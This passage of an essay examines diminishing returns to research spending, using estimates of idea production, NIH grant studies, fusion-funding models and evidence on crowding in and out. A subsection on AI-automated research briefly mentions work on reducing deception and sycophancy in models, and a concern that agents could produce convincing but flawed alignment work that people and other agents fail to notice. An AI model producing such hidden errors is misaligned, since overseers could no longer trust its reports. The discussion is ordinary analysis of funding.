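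This research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of the fall follows from defining research productivity as growth divided by research effort. If growth had stayed the same, the 23-fold rise in effort would have meant a 23-fold fall in productivity. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. Research productivity has also fallen in narrower areas. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms in the sample.

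The narrower cases matter because the economy could have escaped diminishing returns by opening new product lines as old ones were exhausted, the way electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at both the economy as a whole and the narrower cases, and found a decline in each.

Logarithmic returns predict this seemingly alarming finding. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the effects of independent breakthroughs multiply, so two that would each halve a cost together cut it to a quarter. If the number of breakthroughs rises with the logarithm of effort, performance rises as a power of effort, and steady exponential improvement requires exponentially growing effort. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

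The OECD notes that the use of a percentage growth rate is disputed. If breeders with a constant budget add two bushels per acre to a crop's yield every year, growth is 4% when the yield is 50 bushels and 1% when it is 200. Research productivity as defined above has fallen fourfold, even though the yearly gain in bushels is the same.

### From growth rates to η

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey methods for estimating the equation behind this work, which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

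growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is current research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort at a given time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but if λ is less than 1, the growth rate rises by less because researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

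The ratio r = λ/β sums up the long-run return. If research effort had been k times as large in every year, A would eventually be about k^r times as high. To get from r to η, an evaluator has to decide how the good done depends on A:

- If the good done is proportional to A, then η = 1 − r.
- If every doubling of A does the same amount of good, then η = 1.
- If A only lowers the cost of a fixed task, then η = 1 + r, because halving a $100 bill saves $50 and halving it again saves only $25.

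The next table applies the first rule. The figure for chips is the growth rate of chip density, about 35% a year, divided by that of research effort, about 6.8%. The other figures are central estimates by Erdil and colleagues.

| Technology | Estimate of r | η if good done is proportional to A |
|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.82 | 0.18 |
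| Linear programming software | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Programs that solve logic problems (SAT solvers) | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Chip density | about 5 | about −4 |

Research on chips, the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, has strongly increasing returns if a chip with twice as many transistors is twice as valuable, but logarithmic returns if every doubling is worth the same. The data on chips can't settle which is right, because a chip's value depends on what people do with the transistors. For productivity in general, valuing every doubling equally seems better. Cotton-Barratt notes that quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% rise in income is worth about as much to a rich country as to a poor one.

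### How well the numbers are known

The estimates in that table differ greatly in quality. For computer vision, linear programming and SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for the speed of progress and had to combine it with deliberately vague prior assumptions. The 90% range for r in linear programming is 0.25 to 3.1.

There are 67 years of data for the US economy, but research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that the data provide only about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The estimate of r is fairly precise if λ is positive, with a standard error of 0.056, but the estimate of λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82.

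The estimates of λ are too imprecise to be much help in estimating what more researchers would achieve now. With technology at a given level, progress is proportional to I^λ, so the marginal value of current effort is proportional to I^(λ−1), and the relevant η is 1 − λ. The usual 95% range for that η runs from about −1.9 to 1.3, which covers every row of the first table except the top one. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. They don't claim that λ is zero, only that belief in an effect has to rest on other evidence.

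The estimate for chess is clearer because effort on Stockfish did not simply rise in step with its performance. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day and estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. That makes η about 0.6 for current effort, so a thousandfold difference in effort corresponds to a factor of about 67. The estimate could still be biased, since developers may put in more work when progress looks promising. The simpler method of dividing Stockfish's growth in efficiency by its growth in effort gives an r of 2.4, about three times the more careful estimate. The figure for chips in the table relies on this simpler method.

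### Harder to find or harder to use

Productivity growth measures ideas only after firms have put them to use. If breeders develop better seeds but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* points out, and research productivity appears to fall. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use 45 years of patents from US firms to separate producing ideas from using them. They find that patents per unit of research input have risen on average, and that the percentage rise in patents associated with a 1% rise in research input has been flat or rising. Firms' growth after allowing for their patents has declined.

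According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, though the data are too variable to establish that it rose at all. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, has tripled. That increase partly answers the worry that firms are patenting smaller ideas. However, the stock market now values the average patent less than it used to.

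*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports sharply rising returns in US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, measured by productivity. It adds that new ideas seem to make rivals' technologies obsolete faster. If so, some of a firm's return comes at its competitors' expense, and the return to society may have risen less than the return to the firm, or not at all.

An evaluator using the three-factor estimate needs to know whether good ideas have become harder to find or harder to put to use. If they are as easy to find as ever but seldom get used, the field is as tractable as before, and the evaluator should lower the importance of its results because many will go unused. Lowering tractability as well would count the same problem twice. Neither side of the dispute has measured η for a field. Patent counts have the same weakness as theorem counts, because the total can grow in proportion to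 effort while the number that matter grows more slowly.

### Marginal grants

Other studies estimate the effect of giving a funder somewhat more or less money. Review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, score applications, but funding depends on an application's rank within its panel, so one application can be funded while another with the same score is not. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat used the resulting windfalls to some research areas to estimate the effect of extra money. In the summary by Myers, $10 million more from the NIH led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. A similar study by Myers and Lanahan used state programmes that top up grants from the US Department of Energy, and found about 2.9 extra patents per $1 million.

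These are estimates of marginal value, but one slope can't determine η, which describes how the slope changes. The comparison also doesn't show that energy research is a better use of money, because the two studies counted patents differently and a drug patent may be worth far more than a typical energy patent.

In 2025 Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat asked what the world would have lost if the NIH had been 40% smaller. They used the agency's priority scores from 1980 to 2007 to identify the low-priority grants that would not have been funded, and looked for links between those grants and 557 small-molecule drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 51.4% of the drugs had patents citing at least one publication from these grants.

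A citation is weak evidence of dependence, so that figure doesn't show that half of the drugs depended on the last 40% of the budget. Of all the drugs, 59.4% cited some NIH-funded publication, and 87% of those cited at least one low-priority publication. If low-priority grants produce 40% of NIH-funded publications, a patent that cited four of these publications at random would also have an 87% chance of citing at least one low-priority publication. When at least a quarter of a drug's citations had to go to low-priority research, 11.7% of the drugs qualified.

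The direct links are more informative about the returns curve. Forty drugs had patents directly linked to NIH support, and 14 of them (35%) were linked to a low-priority grant. Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, adds that there was no sign of lower quality in the cases linked to these grants. If all 14 drugs would have been lost without the grants, the last 40% of the money produced 35% of the results, which is almost proportional and implies an η of about 0.16. With only 40 drugs, the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and η anywhere from about 0.6 to −0.4. The result doesn't rule out logarithmic returns, because a 40% cut would also lose 35% of the results on a logarithmic curve that started from about a quarter of the NIH's actual spending. It does suggest that the NIH's reviewers were not very good at ranking the grants that would lead to drugs highest,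 and returns diminish quickly only if funders can tell the best opportunities from the rest.

Giving each scientist a larger grant may have a different effect. *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) compares scientists who won their first major NIH grant before the agency's budget doubled, around the turn of the century, with others who won theirs near the end of the doubling. It matches each group with scientists who had no such grant, for 14,547 scientists in all. The later grants were about 16% larger, but the winners published 14% fewer papers over the next five years, and these papers received 16% fewer citations. Taken at face value, these figures imply that papers per grant dollar fell by about a quarter.

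Lerchenmueller attributes the fall mainly to top scientists, who chose safer and less novel projects when money was easier to get. Because the funding climate changed between the two groups, the study can't isolate the effect of giving one laboratory a bigger grant while everyone else's stays the same. Treating the result as a laboratory's returns curve would therefore be a mistake, since it would imply that extra money made laboratories produce less.

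By contrast, *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) surveyed German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns over some ranges of size and at least constant returns elsewhere, so some of the groups were too small. But good leaders may attract both more staff and better staff, in which case the results would overstate how much size itself raises productivity.

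### When a field is too small

If returns increase at first, a field can be too neglected to be a good use of money. For example, a field might produce nothing until someone has bought a $10 million instrument, and have logarithmic returns after that. If R is total spending in millions of dollars, total value is then a · ln(R/10). The average value per million dollars is highest, at about a/27, when R reaches 10e, or about $27 million.

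An identical field that already has its instrument and has spent $20 million offers a return of a/20 on its next million. This is better than the new field can offer at any level of spending, and it remains so until the established field has spent more than $27 million. But an evaluator who gave the two fields equal tractability scores would rank the new one twenty times higher once it had spent its first million. The new field might suit a funder with $30 million, but a donor with $5 million should give to it only if others are likely to supply the rest.

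Set-up work need not involve equipment. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone knows which of its problems are easy, so later researchers can achieve more than the first ones. It also objects that returns diminish more slowly in bigger problems, which contain more subproblems of each difficulty. This is true but doesn't undermine the framework, because combining ten identical fields into one multiplies importance by ten and divides neglectedness by ten, which leaves the product unchanged.

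Feng argues that most real returns curves are S-shaped, because of set-up costs, learning from experience, and technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Solar power is one of Feng's examples. Global investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng thinks a preference for neglected technologies could lead donors to miss the stage at which extra investment has the most effect.

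Learning alone still gives diminishing returns here. If costs fall by 20% with every doubling of total production (an illustrative figure), each extra panel reduces the cost of later panels by less than the previous one did, but the saving applies to more panels each year. When annual production grows in proportion to the total, these two effects nearly cancel, and the marginal value of learning falls with an η of about 0.32. A technology with one-thousandth of the production would then be about nine times better to support, other things being equal, and dividing by R would exaggerate its advantage more than a hundredfold. Feng is right that crowding should count for much less than the formula suggests, but it should still count somewhat unless adoption brings other benefits.

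### Thresholds and coordination

Antonin Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* argues that political and social reform can have increasing returns. An institution may resist pressure until the pressure reaches a critical mass, then change completely. In Broi's example, two donors can each support a reform or an ordinary charity. Together they do 2 units of good if both choose the reform and 1 if both choose the charity. If they split, the reform fails and the charity produces 0.6.

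If Alice assumes that Bob will support the charity and looks only at her own contribution, giving to the charity adds 0.4 and giving to the reform adds nothing. If there is a probability p that Bob will support the reform, the expected total is 0.6 + 1.4p if Alice supports the reform and 1 − 0.4p if she gives to the charity. Alice should therefore support the reform if p is more than about 22%. She could also ask Bob what he plans to do. Broi thinks donors like these would be willing to coordinate but may never consider it, because they habitually look for the easiest gains and assume diminishing returns, and so overlook the reform. The same habit makes saving up for a large project look pointless.

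Broi concedes that examples are hard to find, because donors rarely know where the threshold is. When the threshold is unknown, expected returns can diminish even though the outcome is all or nothing, as in the box model. Increasing returns are a more serious worry when the threshold is known, such as the price of an instrument.

80,000 Hours, in a passage that Broi quotes, expects diminishing returns after a problem has received a large amount of resources, so returns could increase before that. A natural defence of the three-factor estimate is that increasing returns occur mostly inside organisations. A laboratory needs a minimum team, some equipment and an administrator, but a field with twenty working laboratories has already paid these costs many times over, and further money can go to whichever laboratory or new project looks best. The German results are consistent with this defence,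 since they show increasing returns within groups, but they do not establish whether returns increase or diminish across a field.

The defence is weaker when a whole field has to share one facility. Lerchenmueller's extreme case is the Large Hadron Collider, which cost $8 billion, split among several countries, and needed several thousand physicists and engineers. The defence is also weaker for a field with only two or three groups. In the earlier example, the field's output doubled when the money could open new laboratories, but rose by only 41% when it had to go to existing ones. A very small field may therefore have poor returns to its next grant until it has enough groups, or enough people able to start them, to use the money well.

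## When the problem would be solved later anyway

The three-factor formula relates good done to resources spent and doesn't include time. An evaluator who counts all of a solution's future benefits as its importance therefore assumes that the world would otherwise never have it. But as Cotton-Barratt points out, people are likely to solve most solvable research problems eventually. If extra funding produces a vaccine in 2039 that other laboratories would have produced in 2040, the funding adds one year of the vaccine's benefits.

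### How far a dollar moves the solution

Suppose a problem takes a fixed but unknown amount of spending to solve, and other funders will spend R(n) dollars on it in year n, whatever anyone else does. An extra dollar today leaves them one dollar less to supply. If the problem would have been solved in year n, they would have taken 1/R(n) years to supply that dollar, so the solution arrives 1/R(n) years earlier. For example, if other funders will be spending $5 million a year when the problem is solved, an extra $1 million today brings the solution forward by a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks.

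If having the solution one year earlier is worth B(n), the extra dollar is worth B(n)/R(n). Nobody knows the year of the solution, so the evaluator averages over the possible years, where q(n) is the chance that the solution arrives in year n:

value of a dollar = sum over all years of q(n) · B(n)/R(n)

Cotton-Barratt simplifies this with three assumptions. First, annual spending grows at a constant rate f. Second, a year of benefit has the same present value, B, whenever it comes, which is plausible if the benefit grows with the economy about as fast as discounting shrinks it. Third, the difficulty follows the box model, with a probability p that the problem is solved at a level of total spending between z, the amount spent so far, and y, an upper limit.

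Total spending then grows at the rate f too, and the chance of success is the same each year, at about f·p/ln(y/z). The amount by which a dollar advances the solution, 1/R(n), shrinks at the rate f. Adding up the years gives

value of a dollar ≈ (B/R(0)) × p/ln(y/z)

The growth rate cancels out because faster growth makes an early solution more likely, but also means that a dollar spent today brings a later solution forward by less time. The terms B, 1/R(0) and p/ln(y/z) are again importance, neglectedness and tractability.

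Cotton-Barratt's other formula, kB/z, is for a funder deciding whether to do some research this year or next. Here k is the same tractability, p/ln(y/z). An extra dollar raises the chance of having the solution during the coming year by k/z, which is worth kB/z. It also raises that chance in each later year, but by less and less, because total spending keeps growing. If spending grows by 5% a year, the benefit over all years is about 20 times the first year's, and 20 × kB/z equals kB/R(0). An evaluator who instead multiplied k/z by a century of benefits would get 100 × kB/z, five times too much.

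### The fusion example

Cotton-Barratt illustrates the formula with fusion power, using round guesses. Working fusion is worth $1,000 billion a year, the world spends $5 billion a year on the research, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is today. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so

(1,000/5) × (0.5/4.6) ≈ $22 of benefit per dollar

Cotton-Barratt takes this as a sign that the world may be investing too little in fusion, and that a calculation with better numbers might be worthwhile.

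The $22 is an average over very different cases. If spending grows by 5% a year (an illustrative figure), total spending takes about 94 years to rise a hundredfold. The table shows what extra money today achieves if the problem would otherwise be solved at the start, middle or end of that period.

| Solution was due | Annual spending by then | $1 billion today brings it forward by | Benefit per dollar |
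|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $5 billion | 73 days | $200 |
| In 47 years | $50 billion | 7 days | $20 |
| In 94 years | $500 billion | 18 hours | $2 |

Early solutions account for most of the value. In this example, success within ten years has only about a 5% chance but contributes nearly 40% of the $22. If fusion had no chance of working until total spending reached ten times today's level, and still had a 50% chance by a hundred times, the estimate would fall to about $4. The upper limit matters much less. If it took a thousand times today's spending to reach a 50% chance, the estimate would be $14.

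The extra dollar also saves other funders a dollar once someone solves the problem. Cotton-Barratt counts this saving separately, discounting it for the wait and again if those funders would use the money less well. With an interest rate of 3% and a freed dollar worth 80 cents, the saving adds about 14 cents to the $22. It matters more when a problem is close to being solved and solving it has modest benefits.

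The model doesn't suit research that yields a single benefit, such as breaking a cipher to read one message, because there is no yearly stream of benefits to bring forward. Cotton-Barratt expects the model's simplifications to cause errors of perhaps a factor of two or three in most cases.

### When AI does more of the research

The growth rate cancels out only if it stays constant. If annual effort in the year the solution arrives is ten times larger than expected, a unit of today's work brings the solution forward by a tenth as much. For example, an extra year of one person's work brings a solution forward by about 3.7 days in a field of 100 researchers, but by only about nine hours if the field has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers by the time it succeeds.

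AI systems could produce an increase like this in some kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten faults in AI models that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs). Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, looked at the score and tried again. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to devise methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this.

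The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. But excluding the training experiments, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Agents do less well at much of the everyday work of an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance is uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of that rise may come from researchers changing which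 tasks they delegate. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Hours of agent work are a poor measure of growth in research effort. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, but that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI expected the hardest tasks to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thought computing power might also become a tighter limit.

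Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour it takes to speed up research that also needs computing power. Cotra starts from a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Cotra concludes that AI may have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

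Cotra reasons partly from a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. In that model, ten times the labour with the same computing power gives about 3.2 times the progress. Today's work would then bring a later solution forward by about a third as much as it would without the extra labour, rather than a tenth.

Today's work loses the most value in research that agents can do cheaply and check automatically, if the answer can wait. A clear example is searching for training methods that improve a score on an existing benchmark. Work that could produce an answer within a year or two keeps more of its value, because the answer may arrive before most of the extra labour does.

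Work also keeps its value where agents can't add much useful effort. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in such research agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. If so, human judgement will remain scarce, and a year of human work today will bring an answer forward by about as much as it would have without the agents. The same is true of research that depends on slow experiments, such as a medical trial that follows patients for five years. Building new benchmarks may become more valuable, since the agents in Chen and colleagues' study need a benchmark to optimise.

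Donors can save their money until research gets cheaper. If fusion research becomes ten times cheaper for everyone in five years, and the other assumptions stay the same, a dollar spent today is worth about $9 instead of $22. More than half of that $9 comes from the 3% chance of success in the next five years. A dollar kept for five years and then spent is worth about $41, even without interest. Researchers can't save this year's labour, but they could spend the time learning skills that will still be scarce. Waiting is a mistake if the price doesn't fall, or if the answer comes too late to be useful.

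### Problems with a deadline

Some answers are useful only if they arrive by a certain date. A way to deflect an asteroid, for example, is worthless after the impact. Finding it a week sooner achieves nothing if it was already going to arrive in time, or if it will still be late. So the evaluator should estimate how much an extra dollar raises the chance of having a solution by the deadline.

Under logarithmic returns, that increase is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total that people will have spent on the problem by the deadline. Neglectedness therefore depends on this total rather than current spending, so a field that is tiny today isn't neglected if it will receive billions before anyone needs the answer.

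If the date of the deadline is uncertain, the speed-up model becomes useful again. Suppose having an answer in time is worth $1,000 billion, and the deadline has a 2% chance of falling in any given year. Having the answer a year earlier is then worth 2% of $1,000 billion, or $20 billion, which the evaluator can use as B. If the deadline is more likely to fall in some years than in others, B varies from year to year.

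An uncertain deadline also gives a reason to put extra weight on scenarios in which people need the answer early. Less work will have gone into the problem by then, so each unit of work is more likely to make the difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied this argument to the safety of general-purpose AI, comparing scenarios in which such AI arrives within 20 years with scenarios in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of work aimed at the early scenarios, divided by the value of work aimed at the late ones, is the product of three ratios:

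- how probable the early scenarios are compared with the late ones
- how relevant today's work would be in the early scenarios compared with the late ones, since people can see more clearly what will be useful soon
- how much work people will do in total before the late deadline compared with the early one

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so work aimed at the early scenarios came out about three times as valuable, even though those scenarios were less than a quarter as likely. Individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest answers to each question gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. These figures are out of date for AI, but the calculation works for any problem with an uncertain deadline.

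The result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that returns are logarithmic. If returns follow a square root instead, a tenfold difference in total work contributes a factor of only 3.2, and the product falls to about 1, so neither set of scenarios has an advantage.

The second assumption is that today's work doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that adding 1% to all the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher after that. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the total work before each deadline no longer matters. The median estimate was that the late scenarios had already received three times as much work as the early ones, so a 1% increase takes a third as much work for the early ones. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours the late scenarios. Cotton-Barratt thinks the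 truth probably lies between the two models.

Early scenarios also matter when a project would help whatever the deadline turns out to be. Suppose total spending by the deadline, r, is equally likely to be $100 million or $1.9 billion. The average is $1 billion, but the expected value of an extra dollar depends on the average of 1/r, so it is the same as if spending were certain to be $190 million. Using the $1 billion average would undervalue the dollar by a factor of about five.

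Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the view that people can do more good in scenarios where advanced AI comes early. It recommends making separate estimates of how likely each scenario is and how much a given strategy would achieve in it. This matters because strategies take different amounts of time to pay off. Persuading more people to enter a field may take decades to produce results, so it does little for the early scenarios. Success may also be worth more in some scenarios than in others, and the three ratios leave out this difference.

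A deadline can also come too early for extra work to help. If a treatment needs at least three years of trials and patients need it within one, another dollar cannot produce it in time, even if 1/r is very large because hardly anyone has worked on it.

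## How other funders and the supply of researchers respond

The speed-up model assumes that other funders don't react. Cotton-Barratt expected this to be roughly right, but noted that it could fail in either direction. New money may attract other funders by convincing them that a field is worthwhile, which economists call crowding in. It may also use up the best opportunities and lead others to put their money elsewhere, which is called crowding out. GiveWell compares the two to buying from a wedding registry. Once a guest has bought the toaster, the next guest spends the money on something else. But if the couple asked for twelve place settings and have only six, other guests may want to complete the set.

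### Adding the response to the estimate

Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the change in other people's spending on a field when someone adds a dollar. The field's total then changes by 1 + ρ dollars. If a dollar does v units of good in the field, and other people's money does w per dollar in its alternative use, then

value of an extra dollar = v(1 + ρ) − ρw = v + ρ(v − w)

Suppose v is 10 and other funders withdraw 70 cents for every dollar added, so ρ is −0.7. The withdrawn money does 4 units of good per dollar elsewhere. The field gains a net 30 cents, which does 3 units of good, and the other 70 cents do 2.8 units elsewhere. The extra dollar therefore does 5.8 units of good instead of 10. In the table, v stays at 10 and the other funders' response varies.

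| Response of other funders | ρ | w | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | any | 10 |
| Withdraw 70 cents | −0.7 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Withdraw the whole dollar | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Add 50 cents from worse uses | 0.5 | 4 | 13 |
| Add 50 cents from better uses | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

In the last row, crowding in does harm because the field has drawn money away from something better. People who cite the money their grants attracted usually leave out w. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a charity and a government that each spend $5,000 on a programme that saves 1,000 lives, where the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. GiveWell credits the charity with the difference, 750 lives, at about $6.67 per life. Ignoring the government's money would give $5 per life, and counting it as the charity's own would give $10.

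GiveWell (2011) warned against taking claims about attracting other funders' money at face value, and thought that governments and other large funders often have much better options than small donors do. If so, w is high, which makes crowding out less of a loss and crowding in less of a gain.

Crowding out can nearly erase a large difference between fields. Suppose a dollar does 100 units of good in one field and 10 in another, and w, the good done by each dollar that other funders move elsewhere, is 4. If other funders would withdraw 90 cents for each dollar added to the first field and nothing from the second, the net good from an added dollar is 13.6 units in the first field and 10 in the second. Crowding out may be this strong in a field that looks neglected today if several large funders are already preparing to enter it.

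The effect of extra money also depends on when other funders respond. Cotton-Barratt guessed that it would not change other funding in the very short term, might attract more in the medium term, and would perhaps displace some in the long term. In the fusion example, suppose that a dollar today leads others to spend a dollar less in ten years. If fusion works before then, the extra dollar has had its full effect. If fusion takes longer, total spending by the time it works is the same as it would have been without the extra dollar, so fusion arrives no sooner. Solutions within ten years account for nearly 40% of the original $22, so about $8.50 is left, plus whatever value comes from spending the withdrawn dollar elsewhere.

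### What happens to rejected applicants

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared scientists whose NIH applications scored just above the funding line with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the grant. Over the next five years, the winners published only about one more paper than the others. Jacob and Lefgren thought this understated the effect of a grant, because rejected scientists may have found other funding that the data didn't show.

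If the rejected scientists replaced a share s of the grant money from other sources, comparing them with the winners captures only 1 − s of the effect of a full grant. For illustration, if s is 60% and each winner publishes one extra paper, a full grant produces 2.5 papers. If the replacement money would otherwise have paid for equally good work by someone else, the grant still adds 2.5 papers to the world, though 1.5 of them come from other laboratories. The grant adds just one paper only if the replacement money would otherwise have achieved nothing.

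Rejected applicants often find money. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* followed applicants for an early-career award in medical research. Of the 65 winners, 72% later received NIH funding, as did 58% of the 180 rejected applicants. Part of the 14-percentage-point gap may be due to the selectors picking stronger candidates.

The early-career comparison helps check claims that small grants attract large ones. *Evaluating the impact of clinical and translational pilot funding* reports that 14 pilot projects costing $589,936 led to $8,982,331 in later awards, or $15.23 per dollar. The study had no comparison group. If its rejected applicants did as well relative to winners as those in the early-career programme, about four-fifths of that money would have come without the pilot grants, and the return would be closer to $3. Even that $3 is mostly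 a transfer from other applicants, because the NIH's budget doesn't grow when one laboratory writes a better application. The field gains money only if the applicant who loses the grant works outside it.

Comparisons around the funding line may become harder. From January 2026, the NIH is moving away from the published cut-off scores that had largely decided which applications it funded, according to Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines* (2025).

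### Does public money attract private money?

*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) looks at whole university departments, covering 3,460 science fields at 266 US universities from 2010 to 2014. When federal funding of a field rose by 1%, its funding from industry rose by 0.47%, from nonprofits by 0.41%, and from state and local government by 0.22%.

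These percentages translate into small dollar amounts because federal money made up 63% of academic research funding and each of the other sources only 5% to 6%. The three amounts together come to roughly 10 cents for each federal dollar, or a ρ of 0.1. The conversion is crude, partly because 30% to 40% of the fields' yearly figures for each of these sources were zero. Lanahan and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, and all three of their models failed one of the standard checks on the method. Funding from all sources may rise together for another reason, such as a department hiring a prominent researcher.

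Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2014), in *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment*, found a larger response while the NIH budget was doubling from 1998 to 2003, when each federal dollar brought a university another 26 cents from elsewhere. NBER's *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R and D*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the same work, reports 33 cents, compared with only eight in previous studies. After 2006, when federal money was harder to get, the more research-intensive universities used other sources to keep their spending stable. This is crowding out in reverse, where others spend more when the government spends less. At less research-intensive universities, total spending fell, and winning a federal grant still helped to attract other money, perhaps because it signalled quality.

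With v at 10 and w at 4, a ρ between 0.1 and 0.26 raises the value of a dollar to between 10.6 and 11.6. This increase is far too small to change a ranking in which fields differ by factors of ten. It may also be an overestimate, because these studies measure what a university gains. If a company moves a cancer contract from one university to another that has just won a federal grant, the second university gains money but total funding for cancer research doesn't rise.

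Research grants can bring in more private donations but make them smaller. Gannaway, Heutel and Price found this for National Science Foundation grants in *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education*, which studied every private donation to a large public university from 1938 to 2012.

Recent turmoil in US science funding suggests that private money can replace only part of a large loss of public money. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of surveyed philanthropies were changing their grants in response to federal policy or considering doing so. The Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers. But foundations and nonprofits supply only about 15% of the money for research at US universities and nonprofit institutes. The administration proposed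 cutting federal funding for basic and applied research by 37%, though Congress then passed a nearly flat budget. If the federal share is still near 63%, a cut that size would have removed about 23% of academic research funding, more than foundations and nonprofits give in total. Other funders may therefore replace most of a small loss, or withdraw money in response to a small gift, but be unable to offset a large change.

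Replacement money may also buy different research. NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?* summarises work by Babina and colleagues, who found that federally funded university research is less likely than privately funded research to produce patents and more likely to lead to start-ups. If a problem's importance depends on anyone being able to use the results, a dollar of company money is therefore a poor substitute for a dollar of federal money in the same department.

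### When money outruns people

Even if other funders don't react, a field that gets 10% more money may not do 10% more research. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who cost $200,000 each, and a new funder adds $2 million a year to the existing $20 million. If nobody else is qualified to join, employers bid against each other until each researcher costs $220,000. The new funder employs nine people and may count their work as its achievement, but the older funders can now afford only 91, so the field still has 100 researchers.

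More generally, suppose that a 1% rise in pay attracts ε% more researchers (ε is the Greek letter epsilon). Then a 1% rise in the field's budget brings

increase in researchers = ε / (1 + ε) %

and the rest goes into higher pay. If ε is 0.5, a third of the new money buys extra research. If ε is 1, half does, and if ε is 4, 80% does.

Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found in US wage data that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30% to 50% too high. If so, an evaluator would have to cut them to between 67% and 77% of their original size. Employers who receive no government money also have to pay the higher wages, so the spending can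 crowd out their research even if none of them decides to leave the field. Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2000) argues that the United States had subsidised companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them.

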